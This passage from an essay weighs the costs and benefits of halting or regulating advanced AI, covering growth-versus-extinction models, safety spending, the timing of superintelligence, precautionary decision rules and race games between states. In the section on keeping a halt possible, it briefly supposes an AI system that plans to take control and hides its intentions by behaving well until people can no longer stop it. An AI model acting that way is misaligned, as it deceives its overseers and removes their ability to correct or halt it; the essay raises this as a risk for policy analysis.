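Applying the rule requires a figure closer to the mean survey answer than to the median usually reported in headlines. The mean is less robust than the median, and in the latest AI Impacts survey it was nearly twice as high.

Averaging p alone works only if r is the same whichever expert is right, and it may not be. Suppose an agreement would remove 80% of the risk in the safe world, where AI is easy to control, but only 20% in the dangerous one. The average reduction in risk is then about 1.0 percentage points, but multiplying the average p by the average r would give 2.5. This matters for people who think AI is very dangerous because it's very hard to control, since the same difficulty could make the agreement they want fail.

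### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied how much risk people should accept for the benefits of AI. The first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses when to stop using AI and keeps the living standards it has reached. Jones says he made up the 1% to show how the trade-off works.

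In this model, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

g ≥ δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American today v is about 6. The risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gained, and it makes sense to start. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, and staying alive becomes more valuable by comparison. When v reaches 10, they should stop.

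How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they already are. Society should then use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it shouldn't start in either case, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%.

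Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Society either adopts AI, with some chance that everyone dies immediately, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| What successful AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
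| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

The 4.9% here matches the break-even for a long halt only by coincidence. With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little extra risk, because consumption can benefit a person only up to a limit. Longer lives justify far more risk, because added years of life directly compensate for a chance of losing them. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years.

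Bengio takes the opposite view of almost the same gamble. He thinks that quickly doubling life expectancy through medical advances would not be worth much if it came with a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom, and that it may be better to cure cancer a bit later. His argument for delay is stronger than his argument against the gamble, because Jones's model only compares going ahead now with never doing so. Jones acknowledges that waiting until AI is safer might be the best choice.

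The results also depend heavily on γ, a parameter unrelated to AI. Lashkari pointed out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that studies of how the value of a life rises with income imply a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. Values that low would make the acceptable risks even higher than those in the γ = 1.01 column. Jones prefers 2 or more, as is common in economics. He also finds it unappealing that, with γ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited consumption. Most readers will probably agree, but that is a moral judgement about the result, and the income studies are still evidence against his choice.

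Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which the simpler of Jones's models leaves out. This strengthens the case for caution, because people who will get richer anyway have less reason to accept the risks of AI.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The paper begins with a comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

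The baseline assumes a one-time 1% chance of extinction after ten years and values each life at $10 million. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's national output would achieve half of that reduction. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, drawing the risk uniformly from 0% to 2%, and found that optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output.

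These amounts are enormous, but the paper also contains a counterexample to the claim about non-trivial risks. A 0.1% risk that everybody dies is hardly trivial, yet if everything else stays at the baseline, the best amount to spend on reducing it is zero, because even the first dollar would do less good than a dollar of ordinary consumption. The best amount was also zero in a third of the simulations, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

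The paper also gives a reason to doubt the figures for testing and inspection. Jones's baseline formula implies that spending 1% of output a year for ten years would remove only about 3% of the risk, whereas the worked case assumed 10% for a similar cost. Using Jones's figure would raise the break-even probability for testing and inspection from 1.5% to more than 4%. Inspection might achieve more than spending alone, because it can stop a dangerous project that safety research would not, but that would need evidence.

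Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned whether spending on safety is a separate choice from slowing AI development. Most proposals for reducing AI risk would also slow development, so their cost includes losing some of the growth in Jones's earlier paper. He also pointed out that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, whereas it's less clear what a government would buy with 8% of output to make AI safe. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

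### The cost of delay

The greatest harm from a halt could be the deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, many from ageing and disease, and superintelligence might find cures for both.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it raises life expectancy if

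(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

Most proposals are for delay rather than permanent abstention, so Bostrom's results on timing are more useful. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the initial risk is 20% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and if it is 5%, it is best not to delay. An early launch is often best when safety progress is very slow, too, because waiting then does little to reduce the risk.

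In a more detailed version of the model, safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom concludes that it would often be best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. The pause would still require cooperation if several developers finished AGI at about the same time, since each would have to trust the others to wait.

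Bostrom makes waiting look deadlier than it is by turning an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40 per year. The world's current 170,000 deaths a day are only about one in 130 people per year, because most people are young or middle-aged and won't die for decades. Using this lower rate in the same equations raises the best delay in the 20% case from eight months to about eleven years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age, but it would still be years.

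Delay remains costly even at the actual death rate. About 620 million people would die during a ten-year halt. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, their deaths add $620 trillion to C, and the break-even probability for a halt rises from 6.9% to 22%. If it would have saved one in ten, the break-even probability is 8.4%. People who dismiss the cost of delay need a reason to think the true share is closer to one in ten than to all. Some obvious reasons are that drugs need trials, hospitals need staff, and superintelligence may not arrive on schedule. Bostrom adds that if medicine greatly reduced death rates without superintelligence, a longer delay could be best.

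Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and only their length and quality of life. Häggström thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom openly restricts his analysis to existing people and doesn't claim that it settles policy. A reply apparently written by Bostrom in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends this perspective as one part of a more complex moral view.

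Counting future generations strengthens the case for delaying AI, but not necessarily for giving it up. In Jones's growth model, with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce death rates. If AI halves them, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would also live longer. However, later generations would lose very little from a ten-year delay, and they would never exist if humanity died out. That's why Bostrom's earlier work found that even very long delays could be justified from their point of view.

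Another objection is that adding up expected years of life leaves out something important about extinction. Jones notes that his calculations treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Bostrom's simplest model has the same feature, so it would favour killing 96% of people for certain if the survivors then lived for 1,400 years. Anyone who finds that monstrous has a reason not to accept a 97% risk, although rejecting the model doesn't establish what risk would be acceptable.

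The level of risk worth accepting also differs between people. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch is more likely to be in their interest. Jones finds that people with low consumption should accept more risk in return for growth. A halt designed mainly by healthy people in rich countries could do much of its harm to others.

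Much of the remaining disagreement is about what would happen during a delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they describe an argument its supporters make: researchers may need more capable systems, both to study and to help with safety research. If that's right, stopping frontier development would also stop much of the safety research, and people would die during the delay for very little gain in safety. If researchers can learn what they need from existing systems, a delay of several years could be worth even the losses Bostrom describes.

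## Deciding when the probabilities themselves are in doubt

A government can average conflicting estimates of the risk, but somebody has to choose how much weight each one gets. If no choice of weights can be defended, people will disagree about the weights instead of the probabilities. Uncertainty is called deep when no single probability can be defended, and the published estimates are so unreliable that this suggests the risk of AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have proposed several methods for choosing under deep uncertainty, and not all of these methods favour an agreement.

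### Precautionary principles

The best-known proposals are precautionary principles, which start from the idea that it's better to be safe than sorry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two influential versions. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". A 1998 statement from the Wingspread conference, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

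The Rio version is a reply to people who want proof of danger before governments do anything about AI. It doesn't help much with choosing between incident reporting and a halt, because it doesn't explain how to tell which measures are cost-effective. Bengio's position is closer to the Wingspread version. He argues that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI behave as its developers intend, so we should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about.

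The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls it "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Developers can't prove that superintelligence would be safe, and supporters of a halt can't prove that enforcing one would never lead to war or tyranny, so the principle forbids both courses if both sides bear the burden of proof.

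### Maximin, and what a halt does to the worst case

Maximin is a more precise rule: choose the option with the best worst case. It needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, not their probabilities, so it can be used under deep uncertainty. But it can be absurdly cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields either 7 or 6, and the other yields either 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

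Maximin does not favour the halt in AI development described in the previous section. That halt removed only half the risk, so the worst case is extinction with or without it, and halting adds a cost. This table shows the possible outcomes in trillions of dollars, using the same loss of $8,200 trillion and cost of $200 trillion.

| | Only a halt prevents catastrophe | No catastrophe either way | Catastrophe either way |
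|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | −8,200 | 0 | −8,200 |
| Halt | −200 | −200 | −8,400 |

The worst case under a halt is that people give up the $200 trillion and die anyway. A government following maximin would therefore carry on. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson discusses a similar case, in which a chemical might save a dying lake but would harm the animals that drink from it. He accepts that the precautionary choice is to add nothing.

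An agreement that made an AI catastrophe impossible could still fail the maximin test if its own worst case were catastrophic. If the agreement might produce a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer it. Someone applying maximin who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction would have to reject the agreement, however unlikely the tyranny was.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue maximin in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) by limiting it to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

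1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes considered are realistic.

AI arguably meets Gardiner's conditions that the probability estimates be insecure and the outcomes realistic, although sceptics would dispute the second. Extinction is clearly unacceptable. The condition that people care little about the gains they give up is harder to meet, because people who are ill or poor may care about them a great deal. The guaranteed minimum also has to be acceptable, so the principle can't support a halt that might end in tyranny, even if tyranny is only half as bad as extinction. Incident reporting sacrifices very little, but it doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, because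 a catastrophe could still happen. The principle would support an agreement that was both close to foolproof and free of catastrophic side effects, but it isn't clear that any proposal qualifies.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single rule captures what we mean by precaution, and that a handful of separate practices from navigation match our intuitions better. This seems right for the milder forms of cooperation, which, like keeping a lookout or carrying lifeboats, don't require agreement on a theory of worst cases.

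Minimax regret is a rival rule that gives some weight to the benefits people give up. For each option, you work out how much worse off you could be than if you had chosen differently, and you pick the option with the smallest figure. In the table, carrying on could leave people $8,000 trillion worse off than halting. Halting could leave them at most $200 trillion worse off, so under this rule they should halt. If tyranny is half as bad as extinction, the largest regret from halting rises to $4,300 trillion, and they should still halt. But the answer would be the same if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. Anyone who uses it needs a separate way to exclude far-fetched dangers.

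### Sunstein's version for catastrophes

Although Sunstein rejects the strong principle, he defends a narrower one. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits are distant. And a risk with a known probability differs from an uncertainty without one.

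The first two reasons are about correcting mistakes. They give governments reason to do the expected-value calculation properly, but not to take more precaution than the result supports. Only the distinction between risk and uncertainty could justify extra precaution, and it doesn't establish how much is enough. The point about delay fits AI well if the danger is decades away. People who expect a catastrophe within ten years face a different political problem, since today's leaders might still be in office when it happened.

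### Aversion to ambiguity

Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn they know holds 50 red and 50 black balls than from one that holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. They have the same preference when betting on black. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones even when people have no reason to think the unknown ones are worse.

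One way to turn this aversion into a rule is to judge each option by the most pessimistic probabilities that seem reasonable. If reasonable estimates of the risk of catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 50%, a government would act as if the risk were 50%. Carrying on would then have an expected loss of $4,100 trillion. A halt that halved the risk but added a 2% chance of tyranny would reduce the expected loss to about $2,300 trillion, including the cost of the halt, so the rule would strongly favor it.

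This result depends on being pessimistic about AI but not about the agreement. If the halt might remove as little as 10% of the risk and add as much as ten percentage points to the chance of tyranny, its expected loss on the most pessimistic assumptions is about $4,300 trillion, which is worse than carrying on. The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever sets the limits of the range, since raising the top estimate from 50% to 70% could change the decision. Adding a thousand experts who all said 1% would have no effect.

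Philosophers disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is a good basis for policy. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known, is a better foundation for precaution. Someone who accepts this could support an agreement that fails the break-even test even if every expert put the risk at exactly 3%. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses the philosopher Martin Peterson's more basic objection that the precautionary principle, once made precise, is incoherent as a decision rule because it conflicts with other principles of rational choice. This objection has more force against precaution as a complete theory of decision than as a rough guide to when a government should look harder at a danger.

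### Weitzman and extreme outcomes

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) reached a precautionary conclusion using only standard expected-value reasoning. His starting point was that experience can teach us little about extremes. He put the chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C at about 5%, and by more than 20°C at about 1%, and called these figures "unbelievably crude". Because people don't know how variable the climate really is, they have to allow for the possibility that it is much more variable than their data suggest. This gives the range of possible outcomes a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse.

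A simplified example shows why that matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, a 0.1% chance of one costing $1,000 trillion, a 0.01% chance of one costing $10,000 trillion, and so on. Each disaster adds $1 trillion to the expected loss, so the total depends entirely on where the list stops. In Weitzman's model, the harm grows even faster than the probability shrinks. Under his "dismal theorem", the amount society should give up today to guarantee itself a little more consumption in the future grows without limit as the value placed on the survival of civilisation rises.

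Weitzman calls this a "generalized precautionary principle". It also led him to suggest that economists may not need ambiguity aversion, because ordinary expected-value theory already explains why people should fear unknown probabilities more than known ones. He accepts that anyone can remove the infinity by limiting the possible loss, but the answer then depends on the limit, which nobody knows how to set. In his view, the only legitimate way to avoid the infinity is to have strong prior knowledge that the total damage can't exceed some amount.

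The calculations in the previous section have a limit of this kind, because they count only people alive today and treat everyone's death as the worst outcome. With the loss fixed at $8,200 trillion, doubt about the probability of catastrophe changes the result only if it changes the average probability. Weitzman's theorem therefore gives people who accept that limit no additional reason to halt. People who count future generations, or who fear futures worse than death, have no obvious limit on the loss and should take the theorem more seriously. But they also have no obvious limit on the harm from a tyranny that lasts for thousands of years, and the calculation favours neither side when the losses on both could be infinite.

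### Would tiny probabilities justify anything?

If enormous losses can dominate a decision, a dishonest person can exploit that. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and, in return, promises to use magical powers to save a trillion people from torture. You're almost certain he is lying. But however small a probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims so large that paying him has the higher expected value. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that even a tiny chance of a vast enough outcome should outweigh any ordinary benefit. Some critics think the case for acting on AI risk works the same way.

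One solution is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Without a threshold, a far-fetched scenario can determine the decision if its stakes are high enough. Such scenarios can also support opposite choices. An AI treaty might conceivably prevent extinction, or cause it by some bizarre route, and with probabilities around one in a trillion, nobody could say which was more likely. Another solution is to keep the small probabilities but put a limit on the value assigned to any outcome.

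The main argument against ignoring small probabilities is that any threshold is arbitrary, and whether a risk falls below it depends on how you divide up the risk. A 1% risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 3.7 million per day. A government that assessed the risk one day at a time, and ignored everything below one in a million, would ignore it for the whole century.

Defenders of fanaticism also point to a chain of choices. A 99% chance of saving a million people seems better than saving one person for certain. A slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people seems better still. After enough steps, you prefer a minuscule chance of saving an unimaginable number of people to saving one for certain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the steps, though each looks reasonable. Many people will still find it easier to believe that one of the steps is wrong than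 that they should give Pascal's mugger their wallet.

This dispute matters little when the estimated risk is 1% or more. It isn't fanatical to refuse to board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing. The break-even calculations also don't rely on astronomical losses. With the loss at $8,200 trillion, removing a one-in-a-billion risk would be worth only about $8 million to the whole world.

The objection is stronger when applied to a single decision. If the risk is 1% and an agreement removes a tenth of it, the agreement has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If a small country's membership has a one-in-1,000 chance of deciding whether the agreement succeeds, joining reduces the risk by only one in a million. Someone who ignores probabilities that small would advise every such country to stay out, even if the agreement needed many of them. But on the same figures, a one-in-a-million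 reduction is worth $8.2 billion to the world, which may be more than the cost of joining.

The critics are also right to object when somebody says "even if there's only a 1% chance" without giving a reason to think the chance is that high. People may choose 1% because it sounds modest, when they have no better evidence for it than for 0.001%. At 0.001%, even incident reporting would fail the break-even test. The expert estimates for AI are unreliable, but they are better supported than the mugger's story, in part by a mechanism that scientific panels consider worth studying.

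### Keeping a halt possible

All of these rules assume that governments choose once, with the knowledge they have today. If they expect to learn more, they can do better. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Because development can't be undone, a society that may later learn how valuable the wilderness is has an extra reason to wait. Economists call the value of what a society learns by delaying an irreversible decision quasi-option value.

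Governments can lift a halt on AI development but can't undo an extinction, which seems to support halting at once. However, the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that policies can cause irreversible losses too. Lifting a halt would not bring back people who died waiting for a cure it had delayed. Because both choices risk irreversible losses, the decision depends on how likely and how large those losses are.

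Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 30%, and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. The average risk is 3.09%. A halt that removes half the risk would gain about $127 trillion but cost $200 trillion, so halting now isn't worthwhile. Suppose instead that governments first prepare, for example through a staged agreement, and halt only if they learn that the risk is 30%. The table gives the net benefit of each policy in trillions of dollars.

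| Policy | If the risk is 30% | If the risk is 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt now | +1,030 | −196 | −73 |
| Prepare, and halt only if the risk is 30% | +1,030 | 0 | +103 |

Being able to halt is therefore worth about $103 trillion before subtracting the cost of preparing, even though halting now would be a mistake. The benefit comes from avoiding an expensive halt in the nine cases out of ten where it would achieve almost nothing.

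The example assumes that a later halt would work as well as an early one and have no harmful side effects, and that governments would never halt because of a false alarm. Changing these assumptions one at a time reduces the benefit but doesn't eliminate it. The benefit would be about $95 trillion with a 2% chance of tyranny, about $85 trillion if false alarms occurred in a tenth of the safe cases, and about $42 trillion if a late halt removed only a quarter of the risk.

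The warning wouldn't have to be conclusive to justify a halt. On these numbers, a halt becomes worthwhile once the chance that the risk is 30% rises from 10% to 16%, so a government that waited for proof would wait far too long.

The most important assumption is that the warning comes in time. If preparing costs $12 trillion, the same as testing and inspection in the previous section, it is worthwhile only if a usable warning would come at least 12% of the time in a dangerous world. That isn't a demanding condition, but people who are more worried to begin with need a higher chance of a timely warning to justify waiting. For someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that the risk is 30%, an immediate halt has an expected gain of about $111 trillion. Waiting would be better only if the chance of a timely warning were above 43%, before counting the cost of preparation.

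There is some reason to expect a warning. The break-ins of 2026 led Australia to plan a regulator, and a larger disaster might frighten other governments into acting too, as some forecasters expect.

Even so, the warning could come too late. Bengio says that treaties and regulators take many years, if not decades, to set up, while nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers thought systems as capable as ChatGPT were decades away. He also describes how AI that matched the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and might advance the field from AGI to superintelligence within months. News may also spread slowly, as it did after the Medicare breach. An AI system planning to take control would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it.

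Bengio's point about treaties supports negotiating early more than it supports halting early, because negotiating now would shorten the time between a warning and a halt. But if the main danger is systems that hide their intentions, preparation would help much less, because governments might see nothing unusual until a halt was impossible.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning is also difficult to apply to AI because it assumes that information will arrive whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value*. Some evidence about AI could arrive without further development, such as results from safety research on existing systems. But if researchers can learn how dangerous more capable systems are only by building them, an early halt would prevent them from learning of the danger, while continuing could mean they discover it only by building a system that nobody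 can stop.

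## Why states that would gain from cooperation may still race

The break-even rule identifies what would be best for the world as a whole, but separate governments make the decisions, and each has to guess what its rivals will do. So two governments can end up racing even if both would prefer an agreement.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to race for advanced AI, a prize worth V, or hold back. A state that races alone takes the whole prize, and otherwise the two states split it. If at least one state races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and inflicts a loss of L on each state. The table uses invented values of 10 for V and 40 for L, and lists A's payoff before B's.

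| State A | State B | Payoffs if p is 2% | Payoffs if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Races | Holds back | 9, −0.8 | 0, −8 |
| Holds back | Races | −0.8, 9 | −8, 0 |
| Races | Races | 4.1, 4.1 | −4, −4 |

At a 2% risk, for example, a state that races alone can expect 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 9.

Each state gets 5 if both hold back and 5 − 45p if both race. If restraint itself doesn't lower their payoffs, both prefer joint restraint to joint racing whenever the risk, p, is above zero. If restraint lowers each state's payoff by 1, perhaps through delayed products and inspections, they prefer it only when p is above 1/45, or about 2.2%.

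Preferring an agreement isn't the same as having a reason to keep it. If B holds back, A gets V/2 by doing the same and (1 − p)V − pL by racing. Holding back is A's best reply only if

p ≥ V / (2(V + L))

which is 10% here, or 12% if restraint costs 1.

When the risk is below 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. At a 2% risk, if B holds back, A gets 9 by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4.1 by racing and −0.8 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 4.1 each, although they would each have got 5 if both had held back.

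When the risk is above 10%, each state does better to hold back if its rival does, but to race if its rival races. In the second case the rival has already created the danger, and joining the race gives the state a chance of half the prize. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperation depends on trust. At a 20% risk, a state should hold back if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. At 15% it needs 63% confidence, and just above 10% it needs to be nearly certain.

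The 10% threshold is specific to this example. If each state lost 400 instead of 40 in a catastrophe, the threshold would be 1.2%, and if each lost only 10, it would be 25%. In this game, a second racer also adds no risk. If it raised the risk from 20% to more than 29%, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival were certain to race.

### When the states disagree about the risk

Now suppose A puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 2%. B will race whatever A does, so A races too, although A expects this to end badly for both. A binding agreement would still suit both, because even B expects more from mutual restraint (5) than from a race (4.1). If restraint lowers each state's payoff by 1, B would narrowly refuse, since it would get 4 instead of 4.1. A expects to gain 8 from the agreement and could easily pay B the difference. But a payment just large enough to make B sign would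 not make it comply, since B thinks it could get 9 by cheating.

States can also race when they agree about the danger. If both privately believe the risk is 20% but each thinks the other believes it is 2%, each will expect the other to race. Secret briefings that convinced both governments of the danger would not help, because neither would know the other had been convinced. This is one reason to have joint scientific assessments even when they contain nothing new.

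Governments may also misread each other's actions. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one actor considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. A state that builds a large reserve of computing power in case negotiations fail might convince its rival that it never meant to negotiate.

### What happens when rivals know who is ahead

Developers choose how much caution to sacrifice, not just whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

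A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ set at 2, which means that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

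| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Fewer teams and less enmity make the race safer. Surprisingly, more information about the teams' capabilities makes it more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead.

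Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their two-state model, a state that leads by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

Here e is about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to help a state win.

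When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where the decisiveness parameter m is above about 6 in the case they plotted. They also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

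The historical evidence from Emery-Xu and colleagues is less convincing than their model. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States raced to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a race caused by hidden capabilities. That can explain why the race started but not why it continued, since the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead.

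The atomic bomb is a better example of how a race can become more decisive. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments understood much better what a bomb would require, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 although some of the project's physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. AI companies now publish less than they used to. This may be because they think the race has become more decisive, but ordinary commercial secrecy could also explain it.

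These models suggest that inspectors under an AI agreement should be able to confirm that a state is complying without revealing how advanced its systems are. Keeping this hidden matters most when rivals are close in capability and a small lead could decide the outcome. When the gap is wide, openness may reduce the pressure to race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before learning to reduce its risks, finds that a lagging state with little capability does not deploy such a technology unless it catches up.

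### Experiments on uncertain thresholds

If every state knew exactly which step would cause a catastrophe, none would want to take it. Barrett made this argument about dangerous warming in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. When countries know where the threshold is, and avoiding it is clearly worth the cost, a treaty needs no separate penalty for cheating, because a country that cheated would bring the disaster on itself.

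*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 University of Magdeburg students, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each student could buy ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. The experimenters did not mention climate change.

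In some groups, a spinning wheel set the size of the loss between €10 and €20 after everyone had bought their chips. In others, the wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips. Each condition had ten groups.

| What was uncertain | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 |
| The size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 |
| The threshold | 77.2 | 0 |
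| Both | 79.9 | 0 |

Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of reaching it. The other four had chances between 7% and 20%, and all four failed.

The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 135 chips, the last 15 chips cost you €6 and save you €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra €1 chip bought within that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. You pay the full €1 for a chip that is worth €2 to the whole group but only €0.20 to you, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the return.

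Talking did not solve the problem. When only the threshold was uncertain, students pledged slightly more than when everything was known, but 82% of them then bought less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when everything was known.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty a group could tolerate. In theory, cooperation should fail once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 chips. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid disaster, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, a fifth as wide as the original range, no group avoided it. The paper reports 500 participants, but its results for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, so the students in those two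 conditions were probably the same people.

### How far the experiments apply to AI

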